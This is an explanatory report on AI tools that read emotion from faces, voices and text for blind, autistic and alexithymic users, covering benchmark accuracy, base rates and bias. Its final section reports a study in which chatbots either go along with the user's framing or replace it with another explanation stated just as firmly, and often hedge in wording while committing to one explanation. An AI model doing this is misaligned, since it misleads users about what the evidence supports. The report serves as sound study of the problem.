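# Accuracy, dependence and autonomy in AI aids for social perception

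## What are AI aids for social perception, and who uses them?

A social perception aid is a tool that reports or interprets social or emotional signals for its user. These signals may come from another person's face, voice or writing, or from the user's own body. Some aids run on a phone or on glasses with a built-in camera, and others are general chatbots that people use this way. The main users are blind people, autistic people and people with alexithymia, a difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. These groups overlap but need different things from an aid.

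A blind project manager, for example, might tell a meeting that a launch will slip by a month and hear several seconds of silence. She can also hear a chair creak and then the tone of whoever answers first, but she cannot tell whether the director nodded or two colleagues exchanged a look. If an earpiece reports that the director is smiling, she cannot check this on the spot, though she can ask a sighted colleague afterwards, or ask the director.

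An autistic analyst opens an email from his supervisor that reads, "Fine. Send it when it's done." He can see the full text, including the punctuation, and can reread it and compare it with the supervisor's earlier messages. He is unsure whether its shortness means annoyance, hurry, or nothing. If a chatbot suggests that the supervisor is irritated, he can look for wording that supports that reading. Neither he nor a non-autistic colleague could confirm the supervisor's mood without asking.

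A woman with alexithymia notices her heart racing before a family dinner. She can count her pulse, and she remembers drinking two coffees and climbing a flight of stairs, which could also explain it. A wristband will confirm her pulse, and a chatbot may suggest that she is anxious. Most people would check that suggestion against what they feel, but she finds this hard to do.

### From sensor to advice

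An aid takes input from a camera, microphone, pulse monitor or text box. Its software detects a cue, which is an observable signal such as a smile, nod, pause or word. The aid then adds an interpretation, which is a claim about the feeling or intention behind the cue. Some aids also give advice.

Each step adds assumptions. In the meeting, the camera has to point at the right person in decent light. To report a smile, the software has to interpret the raised corners of the director's mouth as a smile rather than as movement from speaking. "The director is pleased" also assumes that this director smiles when pleased, and doesn't also smile when embarrassed or about to refuse. The advice "Carry on with your plan" also depends on what the project manager wants and what the director has the power to block, neither of which a camera can record.

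Suppose, for illustration, that the cue is right 90% of the time, the interpretation is right in 90% of the cases where the cue is, and the advice is sound in 90% of the cases where the interpretation is right. All three would then be right in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real errors are not spread so evenly, but the advice still depends on both the cue and the interpretation.

An aid that receives only text also misses information. *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a review of research, gives the example of someone exclaiming "look!" in awe while gesturing at a bird in a tree, or in alarm while gesturing at a car running a red light. A transcript shows the same word in both cases, without the tone and gesture that made the meaning clear.

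Radford, Reidinger and colleagues (2025), in *There is just too much going on there*, list three points at which nonverbal communication can go wrong: the sender's signals may not match the sender's intentions, the receiver may not perceive them fully, or the receiver may not interpret them as intended. An aid can help the receiver perceive and interpret signals, but it cannot fix a mismatch between the sender's signals and intentions. For example, if a furious person smiles politely, even a perfect detector will report a polite smile.

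The blind project manager mostly needs the cue, and may prefer to interpret it herself using what she knows about the director. The analyst already has the cue and wants an interpretation. The woman before the dinner has a bodily sensation and needs help naming it.

### Reading others or oneself, live or in rehearsal

An aid that reads other people analyzes the face, voice or words of an observed person, who may not know about it or may object. An aid that reads its own user avoids that problem, but its output may be harder to correct, because the person best placed to correct it is the user, who turned to the aid out of uncertainty.

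Aids also differ in when they work. Live support operates during the encounter, through an earpiece, a display in a lens or a vibration. Training tools are used before or after it, for practice conversations, exercises on faces or a review of what happened. Autistic adults do not always share the common view among developers that live support is the natural goal. Zohar, Benhamou and Laban (2026), in *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults*, held a 90-minute online design session with five autistic men, who asked for a private rehearsal partner that would withdraw its help as they improved. One compared the risk of dependence to a child never taking the training wheels off a bicycle. They wanted to be interrupted for serious mistakes, but to hear about minor ones at the end. Five men from one community network cannot represent autistic adults at large,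 and the researchers had invited them to discuss a training robot, which probably tilted their answers toward training.

### Alexithymia, masking and the double empathy problem

Alexithymia entered the clinical literature in the 1970s. *Investigating alexithymia in autism* (Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia, 2019) describes people with alexithymia as having trouble expressing emotions and telling them apart from one another and from bodily sensations, having little fantasy life, and tending to focus on outer events more than inner ones. One explanation it discusses is "decoupling", in which the body reacts to an emotional situation but the reaction isn't connected to conscious awareness of it.

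Researchers usually measure alexithymia with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, in which people rate twenty statements from 1 to 5. A total of 61 or more counts as high. The method is a little odd, because it asks people who have trouble observing their feelings to report how well they observe them. Kinnaird and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite an experiment in which the questionnaire scores agreed fairly well with a measure based on skin conductance.

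On that scale, alexithymia is common but not universal among autistic people. Kinnaird and colleagues put it at 49.93% of autistic people and 4.89% of non-autistic people. *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, a 2020 meta-analysis, counted 204 of 497 autistic participants (41.0%) and 25 of 508 others (4.9%). Rates among autistic people in single studies range from 33% to 63%, according to the 2026 review *Alexithymia in neurodevelopmental populations*. These rates imply that most people with alexithymia are not autistic. If 20 in every 1,000 adults are autistic, about 10 of those 20 would have alexithymia, along with about 48 of the other 980. This estimate is rough because the comparison groups were small and may not represent the general population, but a tool for people with alexithymia would clearly have many potential users who are not autistic.

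Masking means suppressing autistic traits to meet non-autistic expectations. In the forum posts that Radford and colleagues analyzed, autistic adults described taking acting classes, imitating voices on television, and studying cartoons and commercials to learn the expected reaction to each expression. Others had given up trying to pass as non-autistic, and one had developed a flat voice into a deadpan style and found that people liked it. Zohar and colleagues summarize research on the cognitive, emotional and social costs of masking, and they argue that training based entirely on non-autistic norms may teach people to mask rather than to communicate. The same objection applies to any aid that gives advice, because following advice such as "smile more" means masking, however accurate the aid's detection is.

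The double empathy problem is the view that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Milton (2012), in *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, defined it as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". He argued that non-autistic people's guesses about autistic minds are often wildly inaccurate. He also suggested that because autistic people have to live in non-autistic society, many understand it better than non-autistic people understand them.

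Milton's piece is a short theoretical essay with no new data, but some later evidence fits it. *Mismatching Expressions* (Keating, Sowden and colleagues, 2026) compared the faces of autistic and non-autistic people expressing anger, happiness and sadness. The groups differed in which parts of the face moved and how smoothly, after allowing for alexithymia and face shape, but neither was simply more expressive. Posters in the forum study recalled being told to cheer up when they were in a good mood, and admitted that they had wrongly thought people were angry with them. Researchers still argue over how precisely the hypothesis is stated and how much it explains. If it is even partly right, an aid that only explains non-autistic people to autistic users addresses one side of the misunderstanding.

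### How autistic adults read emotion without an aid

Recent studies do not support the view that autistic people simply cannot read faces, though estimates of how much they differ from non-autistic people vary. In *Intact but Protracted Facial and Prosodic Emotion Recognition Among Autistic Adults*, Jertberg, Begeer and colleagues (2025) tested several hundred autistic and several hundred non-autistic adults. When choosing among seven labels for photographs of posed expressions, autistic adults were as accurate as non-autistic adults but slower, taking 3.2 seconds on average compared with 2.5. The same pattern appeared when participants saw only the eyes, and when they judged how happy or fearful a spoken sentence sounded.

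Kirsch, Drimalla and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced task adaptation and contextual awareness in autistic adults*, found a larger gap in accuracy between 120 autistic and 111 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults were correct about 81% of the time, compared with 88% for the non-autistic adults, and were again slower to respond. Part of the disagreement may come from Kirsch and colleagues' test, whose designers had picked the photographs that best separated strong performers from weak ones. Jertberg and colleagues also drew on a register with a disproportionate number of people diagnosed late in life, whose differences may be less marked. In the Kirsch title, "contextual awareness" refers to how easily the face could be confused with the wrong answers on offer, not to the social situation around the face.

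Autistic and non-autistic people with similar emotional abilities may recognize emotions in different ways. Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook (2026), in *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism*, asked 58 autistic and 59 non-autistic adults to define twenty emotion words, compare the feelings that pairs of photographs aroused in them, and rate the emotion in faces reduced to moving points of light. After controlling for alexithymia, the researchers found no group differences in how well participants understood the words, how consistently they felt the emotions or how well they told them apart. But good recognition was associated with the ability to distinguish one's own feelings among non-autistic participants, and with a precise understanding of emotion words among autistic participants.

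Keating and colleagues read this as support for the idea that autistic people reach the answer by a more deliberate, verbal route, and they suggest that support systems could build on this by teaching users more about emotion concepts. That is plausible, but the study is correlational and did not test whether learning new emotion words improves face reading. The evidence for "no difference" was also weak on several measures, and the sample was mostly white, well educated and British. An earlier experiment gives another reason for caution about what would help. In *Autistic adults exhibit highly precise representations of others' emotions*, Keating, Ichijo and Cook (2023) found that autistic participants had more exact mental images of expressions than non-autistic participants, but that this did not improve their accuracy.

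Some studies have tested how people weigh facial expressions against other evidence, such as the situation. Forbes and Hamilton (2020), in *Autistic Adults Assign Less Weight to Affective Cues*, showed 25 autistic and 27 non-autistic adults videos of students opening exam results, along with the grade each student had expected and the grade they got. Both groups used both kinds of information, and they differed only when the student had done better than expected. In that case, switching from a sad to a happy face moved the ratings by 0.70 points on a nine-point scale in the autistic group and by 0.96 in the non-autistic group. This difference supports the paper's title only weakly, because it reached statistical significance only after the researchers removed one outlying participant. Pelzl, Travers-Podmaniczky and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced impact of nonverbal cues*, studied 18 autistic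 adults and also reported that they gave expression and tone less weight when these clashed with the words. Giving more weight to words is not obviously a mistake, because whether it misleads someone depends on whether the speaker meant what they said.

The effort of reading nonverbal cues may matter more than the scores. Radford and colleagues coded 362 excerpts from WrongPlanet, an online forum for autistic people, where posters described this as conscious, slow and tiring work. One said that by the time they had noticed a smile, worked out what it was and decided to return it, the other person had already concluded that they were unfriendly. Many preferred writing, which has no nonverbal cues to read alongside the words. People who post on a text forum probably like text more than most, so the size of that preference is uncertain. Abilities also varied widely, from a poster who could "read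 people like books" to others who barely noticed nonverbal cues.

An extra 0.7 seconds is awkward in a conversation, though trivial when looking at a photograph. A live aid might save some of that time, but it would add its own processing delay and another stream of information for users who already find there are too many to follow. Some remedies need no software. Drexel University's *'Too Much Going On'*, an account of the forum study for general readers, advises people to say "I'm happy" if their face is blank, and to ask whether a message got across instead of assuming it did.

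### From wearable cameras to chatbots

The first prototypes appeared in the mid-2000s. Rana el Kaliouby and Peter Robinson at the University of Cambridge designed an "emotional hearing aid" for children with Asperger syndrome. The software inferred mental states from facial expressions and head movements. El Kaliouby then worked with Rosalind Picard's group at the MIT Media Lab on a wearable version, which used a small camera to film the listener and vibrated to warn the wearer that the listener was losing interest. At Arizona State University, Sethuraman Panchanathan's group built camera glasses that recognized faces for blind wearers, and later a glove that signaled a conversation partner's expression through small motors on the fingers. These devices needed separate computers and recognized only a few expressions.

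Google Glass, which reached early users in 2013, combined a camera and a display in a light headset, and a team at Stanford University adapted it for autistic children. Other developers tried to make cues clearer instead of detecting them. *Expressive visual text-to-speech as an assistive technology* (2016) describes XpressiveTalk, which turned text into a talking face with an emotional expression and voice. XpressiveTalk's developers tested how well autistic and non-autistic adults could identify the emotions. In 2017, Microsoft released Seeing AI, a phone app for blind people that described scenes and guessed the age and expression of anyone in view.

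All of these were specialized products, and most could output only labels their designers had chosen. Multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, audio or video as input, removed that limit. In 2023 Be My Eyes, a service that connected blind people with sighted volunteers by video call, added image descriptions from OpenAI's GPT-4 and let users ask follow-up questions about a picture. Meta and its partner Ray-Ban then sold ordinary-looking glasses with a camera, a microphone and a voice assistant. Neither product was designed mainly to read emotions, and nor were the general chatbots to which people now give a curt email, a photograph of a room or a description of a racing heart. These chatbots can interpret such cues and give advice in one reply.

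## How accurately can a machine read emotion from a face or voice?

On clear photographs of actors posing one emotion, the best multimodal models do about as well as people. On everyday photographs, video and voice recordings, they usually score between a third and two-thirds, measured against reference labels, the answers testers treat as correct. They do well on happiness and badly on fear, anger and contempt. Most reference labels record the emotion an actor tried to show or observers thought they saw, so a model with a perfect score could still be wrong about what the person felt.

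### How a machine learns to label a face

Specialized classifiers learn from pictures that people have labeled. *SENSES-ASD* (Abu-Nowar et al., 2024) describes one for autistic adults. The classifier was trained on FER-2013, a public collection of 35,887 small grayscale photographs, each labeled as anger, disgust, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear or neutral. Its network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across a picture to detect visual patterns. The last layer uses the results to calculate a probability for each label, and the most probable label becomes the answer. During training, the software compares each answer with the human label and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error.

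The finished system matched 71% of the labels on its training pictures and 66% on validation pictures, which the developers had kept out of the training set. The second figure better measures accuracy on new pictures, because a network can partly memorize its training pictures. Random guessing among seven equally common labels would match about 14%.

A multimodal model can do the same task without special training on faces. The tester sends it a photograph with an instruction such as "pick one word from this list". *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models this way on 11,072 photographs from four standard collections. The instruction listed the permitted labels because current models still do poorly when they have to choose their own words.

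The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that match the reference label. It can mislead when some labels are much more common than others. In one of the four collections, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 35% of the labels even though it answered "neutral" so often that it missed nearly every other emotion.

Two other measures, recall and precision, show this. Recall is the share of angry faces that the system labels as angry, and precision is the share of its "angry" labels that are correct. Testers often combine them into an F1 score, twice their product divided by their sum, which is low if either one is low. GPT-4o's F1 on that collection, averaged over the emotions, was under 7%. Another measure, kappa, is the agreement between two sets of judgments after correcting for chance, where 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

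### What the score depends on

Posed expressions are much easier for a machine to read than everyday ones. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested three models on 672 photographs of 43 actors posing eight expressions, and two of the three reached human level. EMHIC Global's summary, *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, reports that GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.0 84% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on more varied photographs. The best, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 62%, and it fell below 50% on the two hardest collections.

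GPT-4o scored only 23% on those photographs, and its successor GPT-5 did no better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to blurry pictures, which both models tended to label "neutral". The way a tester sends pictures to a model can also sharply lower its score. In one run by AIMultiple, a technology analysis firm, every model reached through one online service scored between 7% and 21%, while every model reached directly scored between 51% and 63%. A drop from 86% to 23% is too large to attribute to blur without checking for a similar delivery problem.

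Accuracy also depends on which emotion labels are permitted. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on short videos from two collections. The model's average F1 was 0.60 with seven labels and 0.38 with eleven, which included contempt, helplessness and disappointment. The videos differed too, so the longer list does not explain the whole drop, but people also find finer distinctions harder. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which four psychology experts rated 2,500 computer-generated portraits for 40 emotions. Agreement between two experts had a kappa of only 0.20 across all 40 emotions and 0.47 across the five on which they agreed most. For one portrait, one expert rated relief at the maximum of 7 while two others saw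 none.

Multimodal models had scored hardly better than chance on the same benchmark, but Hallmen and colleagues showed that the instructions caused much of the poor performance. One prompt required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that found fewer had to make up the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a kappa of -0.001 on the five main emotions under that prompt, and 0.43 under another that gave examples and set no number.

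Hallmen and colleagues then took eleven smaller models with publicly available weights, asked one yes-or-no question per emotion, and used the probability the model assigned to "yes" instead of its written reply. Average agreement with an individual expert rose from 0.43 to 0.55, which is higher than the agreement between two experts. The gain was small and inconsistent on real photographs of posed expressions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a face gets the written reply, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience unless the product uses the probabilities.

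### Whose answer counts as correct

One way to test emotion recognition is to ask people to show a particular emotion and treat that emotion as the right answer. *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices* tested a phone's face-tracking sensor this way. The phone matched the instructed emotion in 68% of recordings, while three human raters averaged 59%. But the raters agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, which suggests that many of the expressions were unclear. The phone's higher score on these recordings is therefore weak evidence that it could read a colleague's face.

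More often, the label comes from raters who look at the picture and vote. A high score then means that the system accurately predicts what observers would think the person feels. That is useful to a blind user who wants to know how the director looks to everyone else in the room, but the director may report feeling something different.

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) used a multimodal model to describe people's emotions as they worked with a robot. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the model's descriptions scored 0.86 against outside observers' labels and 0.69 against participants' own reports. The two scores came from separate studies. Participants also gave their reports only after the task, so memory may account for some of the gap. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' reports of their emotions during service conversations with labels from three outside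 annotators. Agreement was about 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison involved no model, so the low figure reflects how hard it is for people to label a stranger's feelings.

Self-report is not a perfect standard either, least of all for people with alexithymia.

### How closely do faces follow feelings?

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals about emotion. The basic-emotion view, which Paul Ekman developed from Charles Darwin's work, holds that a small set of emotions, usually six or seven, each have an expression that people everywhere recognize. Much emotion software uses these emotions as its labels.

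*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether facial expressions of six emotions are reliable and specific. An expression is reliable if people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific if they rarely make it otherwise. A social perception aid depends heavily on specificity because it infers the emotion from the expression. If people also scowl when they concentrate, the aid can't infer anger from a scowl, even if every angry person scowls.

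The link between an emotion and its predicted facial expression is weak. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies and 3,599 participants, people made the predicted face in an average of 19% of emotional episodes, and the intensity of the face correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.32. Most studies did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion, so its specificity was largely unknown. Among judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 in one study and 25 of 119 in another produced the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Whether a winner was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winner reported being.

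Barrett and colleagues also found that people make the expected face more reliably when asked to pose an emotion than when they feel one. This partly explains why software does so well on actors. The researchers concluded that facial movements carry information, but their meaning varies too much with person, culture and situation for anyone to diagnose an emotion from the face alone.

In a later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found similar numbers. The average co-occurrence between an emotion and its full predicted expression was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The intensity of the reported feeling and the intensity of the expression had an average correlation of 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions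 do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They noted that the association is about one and a half times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses across social and personality psychology. They also objected to some analytic choices, such as excluding studies that compared the same person at different moments.

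Both sides accept that the link is real and differ mainly over what to compare it with. The average effect in psychology is a reasonable comparison for a theory of emotion, but an aid's usefulness depends on how often it is right about one face at one moment, and a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The objection about repeated observations of one person could still matter in practice. A system that had observed a director at many meetings might detect a change from her usual face, which may be a better clue than her resemblance to a standard picture of anger. The benchmarks described here do not test this because they mostly use isolated pictures and clips of strangers.

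### Current models on faces and video

Older face-reading software was clearly worse than people at recognizing expressions. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, from 2020, the eight products recognized an average of 54% of expressions, while human observers recognized 72%. Multimodal models have since matched people on posed photographs, but their accuracy varies widely between emotions. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in Zhang and colleagues' test beside the results AIMultiple published in August 2026 for twelve models then current.

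| Emotion | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11,072 photographs (score, %) | Twelve models, 70 photographs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 82 | 89 |
| Surprise | 63 | not given |
| Neutral | 62 | not given |
| Sadness | 60 | not given |
| Anger | 49 | 22 |
| Fear | 43 | 38 |
| Disgust | 42 | not given |
| Contempt | 9 | not on the list |

Zhang and colleagues call their figures accuracies, but they are probably F1 scores, because for several models the averages equal the F1 scores given elsewhere in the paper. The two columns are therefore only roughly comparable.

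AIMultiple's test was small, with about ten photographs per emotion. The twelve models scored between 51% and 67% overall, and no difference between any two was statistically significant. The best result was no better than one from January. The low figure for anger is somewhat uncertain because a few pictures may be mislabeled. The models called one "angry" face sad in 59 of 60 attempts. They may all share the same fault, but a person might well have called it sad too. Models' answers also varied when AIMultiple submitted the same picture five times. The least consistent model gave its most common answer 81% of the time, and the most consistent did so 97% of the time.

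People also find some of these emotions hard to read. *Development and Validation of the Yonsei Face Database (YFace DB)* reports that human raters recognized about 99% of happy faces in a Korean collection of posed faces, but only 27% to 50% of fearful ones, depending on the type of picture. The models that did well on posed photographs also struggled with fear, mistaking it for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases. Matching human accuracy on fear is therefore a modest achievement. It is also less useful to an autistic user than to a blind one, since many autistic adults already read posed faces about as well as other people do.

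Expressions unfold over time, and people in a Korean test recognized emotions better from moving faces than from still ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that multimodal models mostly fail to use the order of events in a video. When the researchers shuffled the frames of each video, two specialized classifiers lost about 15% of their performance, while the multimodal models scored almost the same as before. Order matters because a smile that fades into a frown would mean something different to the project manager waiting for a response than the same frames in reverse.

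The models also replaced rare emotions with common ones. They often labeled disappointment as sadness but almost never did the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 was 0.60 for happiness and 0.26 for disappointment. Agarwal and colleagues found that Gemini's scores were higher for emotions whose names are more common in English books (a correlation of 0.79), which fits the idea that the models learned more about emotions that people write about often. With only eleven emotions, this evidence is only suggestive. The researchers describe multimodal models as weaker than specialized classifiers, though in their own results Gemini was slightly ahead of both classifiers on the videos with seven labels.

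A newer model, Gemini 3, got 61% right on 800 samples in *EmoS* (2026), a benchmark for emotion in continuous audio and video. A smaller open model reached 70% after the researchers trained it further on the task. Models do better when they only have to judge how strong an emotion is. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reported that the best models rated emotional intensity in videos of actors about as reliably as human coders did.

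### Voices and bodies

Even people often misread emotion from tone of voice alone. *Developmental differences in perceiving arousal and valence from dynamically unfolding emotional expressions* summarizes results for three collections of acted recordings. People recognized 41% to 60% of the emotions from sound alone, 58% to 75% from silent video and 64% to 80% from both together.

Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, compared three Gemini models with people on short acted clips. On voices, the best model got 47% right and people 45%, which is no real difference. On body gestures, it got 71% and people 77%. The model did better than people on positive gestures (85% to 76%) but much worse on negative ones (59% to 77%), and none of the three models identified the gesture for "hurt". Someone who relies on an aid to warn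 them that another person is upset needs it to be accurate on negative gestures, where the model was weaker.

The results for voices also show that recall alone can overstate a system's accuracy. All three models recognized every "disappointed" voice, but they also labeled every jealous and sneaky voice as disappointed. The models were Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 versions, well behind the current ones by the time the study appeared, and the study used only a few dozen clips of each kind.

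Another reason many published scores for specialized voice classifiers are too high is that the same actors speak in both the training and test recordings, so a classifier can use what it has learned about their particular voices. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) retested seven published systems on speakers who were new to them, and their accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. Almost every conversation partner will be new to an aid, so the lower scores are the relevant ones.

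General models can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) played 535 acted German recordings to Gemini and let it describe the emotion in its own words. Its answers matched the intended emotion 30% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.82. It never matched disgust, which it described as annoyance, contempt or resignation. Some of those answers are arguably near misses, and a list of permitted labels would have raised the score. But a user in conversation would hear the free description and the misplaced confidence.

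Words and tone may also conflict, as when someone says "great" in a flat voice. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), two people judged whether the words and tone of 180 recordings matched, and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.46). *Audio System One Model* (2026), which presents another voice system, says the system's estimates describe listeners' impressions and not the speaker's inner state, and advises against using them for high-stakes decisions.

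### Whose faces does the software misread?

The evidence on race is mixed. In the test on 43 actors, the three multimodal models showed no significant difference in accuracy by the actor's race or sex, but with so few actors and such clear expressions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (2023) did report a difference, in two older face readers, FaceReader and DeepFace, tested on Western and East Asian photographs. It used only pictures whose emotion at least 90% of human raters agreed on, so that unclear pictures would not distort the comparison. Measurement invariance is violated when the same score means different things for different groups, so an "anger" score of 0.7 might be strong evidence about one colleague and weak evidence about another.

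Culture may also affect which expressions people make, as well as how well software detects them. Barrett and colleagues describe studies in which students from several countries posed emotions. The poses for anger, fear and surprise had much in common across countries, while those for disgust and sadness varied more. When Barrett and colleagues wrote, they had found no study that measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in remote, small-scale societies during emotional events.

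Age has received less attention. *Developmental differences in perceiving arousal and valence* points out that young adults perform most of the expressions in the standard collections. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will read a seventy-year-old's face.

Autistic people are at particular risk of being misread because of the differences in facial movement that Keating, Sowden and colleagues measured. If most raters are not autistic, their misunderstandings will enter the training data as labels, and the software will repeat them. Amelia Katirai argued in 2025 that emotion recognition at work poses added risks for autistic employees because the training data include few autistic people and the systems rely on non-autistic norms. Research at Rutgers University on very small facial movements suggests that an autistic person's expression may also be too slight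 for observers to notice, in which case raters would label the face neutral. None of the benchmarks above gives a separate score for autistic faces, so the size of the problem in current models is unknown.

The double empathy problem therefore applies to software too. When an autistic user talks to an autistic friend, an aid might read the friend less accurately than the user would.

### How often is an anger alert right?

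Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a colleague is angry in 5% of the moments an aid analyzes, and the aid catches 80% of those moments but wrongly flags 10% of the others.

In 1,000 moments, 50 are angry and 950 are not. The aid correctly flags 40 of the 50, and wrongly flags 95 of the 950. That makes 135 alerts, of which 40 are right, or about 30%. The general formula is:

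share of alerts that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is how common anger is, s is the share of angry moments the aid catches, and f is the share of other moments it wrongly flags. With the numbers above, this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 0.296.

These numbers are invented, but they are not far from what current models achieve. On the EmoS benchmark, Gemini 3 caught 77% of the angry samples, and 67% of its "anger" answers were right. If we assume for illustration that one sample in five was angry, it wrongly flagged about 9.5% of the rest. With the same error rates in a workplace where only 5% of moments are angry, about 30% of its alerts would be right, because other moments would outnumber angry ones by 19 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

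An alert raises the chance that the director is angry from 5% to 30%. That could reasonably prompt the project manager to ask whether anyone has concerns, but it does not justify an earpiece announcing that the director is angry. To make 80% of alerts right while still catching 80% of the anger, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 10% of calm moments to about 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the reference label is correct. If "angry" means that raters would call the face angry, then 30% is the chance that they would, and the chance that the colleague feels angry could be lower.

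False alarms are also more common for some people than for others. If a colleague's resting face looks stern and the aid wrongly flags 20% of her calm moments, only about 17% of the alerts about her will be right. She will also trigger more alerts than anyone else in the office, and a user who cannot check the alerts against her face may conclude that she is hostile.

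## What do language models do when asked what someone meant?

Language models usually settle on one explanation, or give advice that fits only one, even when the user's account supports several. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this interpretive closure. Its evidence comes from early-2025 models. Later work shows that a model's first answer can be much more tentative if the user asks for possible explanations instead of a definite answer.

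### Questions without an answer key

Many of the questions people bring to a chatbot have no reference label to check the answer against, whereas every benchmark for reading faces has one, even if it is unreliable. When the analyst asks what his supervisor meant by "Fine. Send it when it's done", neither he nor the chatbot can look up the answer.

Puzzles that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, differ from the analyst's question because they include facts about what the characters know. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Jessica knows that a magazine is on the table, but she tells Kevin that it is in the bedroom cabinet, where he searches and finds nothing. Because the puzzle includes what Jessica knew, the reader can be sure she was not trying to help. Without that fact, the reader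 could not rule out a mistake. The analyst does not have the equivalent fact about his supervisor.

This makes accuracy a poor way to score the reply. Suppose 45% of supervisors who send such an email are in a hurry, 35% are annoyed and 20% are neither. A model that always answers "in a hurry" will be right 45% of the time, the best any single answer can do. A model that gives all three possibilities with their odds gives the analyst more information, but it gets no credit on a test that accepts only one label. A tester needs to check instead whether the reply allows for every possibility that the evidence doesn't rule out.

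### How models close an open question

Yuan and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts, six each about early romance, teachers and students, workplace hierarchies and friendships. In every prompt, the behavior had several possible explanations, nobody could verify the person's intention at the time, and the explanations implied different next steps. In one, a supervisor had been cold in two meetings although nothing explicit had happened. The researchers sent each prompt once to each of GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash and got 72 replies.

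Only 9 replies (12.5%) were counted as preserving uncertainty. These replies had to say that the matter was unresolved, avoid settling on one interpretation, and give no advice that assumed one. The other replies treated the matter as settled in one or more of four ways.

| Route to closure | All replies (72) | First-person prompts (36) | Third-person prompts (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the user's framing | 20 | 13 | 7 |
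| Reversal of the user's framing | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Advice that assumes one interpretation | 63 | 32 | 31 |
| Cautious wording around one conclusion | 63 | 33 | 30 |

In alignment, the model develops the user's tentative idea into a fuller story. One user described a woman who had laughed at everything they said all evening, then left without mentioning another meeting. Gemini treated the laughter as a strong sign that she was interested. Alignment was most common in replies about romance, appearing in 10 of 18.

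In a reversal, the model replaces the user's idea with a different one and states it just as firmly. In one prompt, a student worried that a teacher didn't think much of them. Claude replied that the student was "probably reading too much into it" and offered another explanation. That may have been comforting, but Claude had no more evidence for its explanation than the student had for the worry.

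Advice can assume an interpretation without stating it. Yuan and colleagues judged that all 18 workplace replies included advice that did this. In a friendship prompt, the user didn't know whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, and Gemini recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation". The researchers count this as closure because it treats the problem as an awkwardness that the friends can repair. Asking the friend is reasonable under either explanation and is probably the quickest way to find out which is true, so the coding seems harsh, and a more lenient coder would have counted less closure.

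In the last route, which Yuan and colleagues call false epistemic signaling, the model uses words such as "maybe" and "possibly" but builds the whole reply around one explanation. Claude did this in 22 of its 24 replies. This route may be the hardest for users to notice because the reply sounds careful.

The replies also varied with who told the story. Alignment was about twice as common with first-person prompts as with third-person prompts, and reversal was twice as common with third-person prompts. The sharpest contrast was between students describing their own teacher (alignment in 4 of 9 replies) and an outsider describing a student's situation (none of 9). Yuan and colleagues suggest that models may support whoever is speaking, but give a teacher or boss the benefit of the doubt when an outsider tells the story, though they say they have too little data to establish this. The prompts'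 wording may also explain part of the difference. One first-person prompt ends "Am I overthinking this?", which invites reassurance, while a comparable third-person prompt ends "What might be going on?"

The figure of nine is uncertain because it conflicts with the counts for each model. Advice that assumed an interpretation appeared in all 24 of Gemini's replies and 23 of GPT-4o's, and false signaling appeared in 22 of Claude's, which leaves at most three replies free of both. The first author also did the coding, and the team discussed it but did not measure agreement between coders. The prompts were based on the first author's own experiences.

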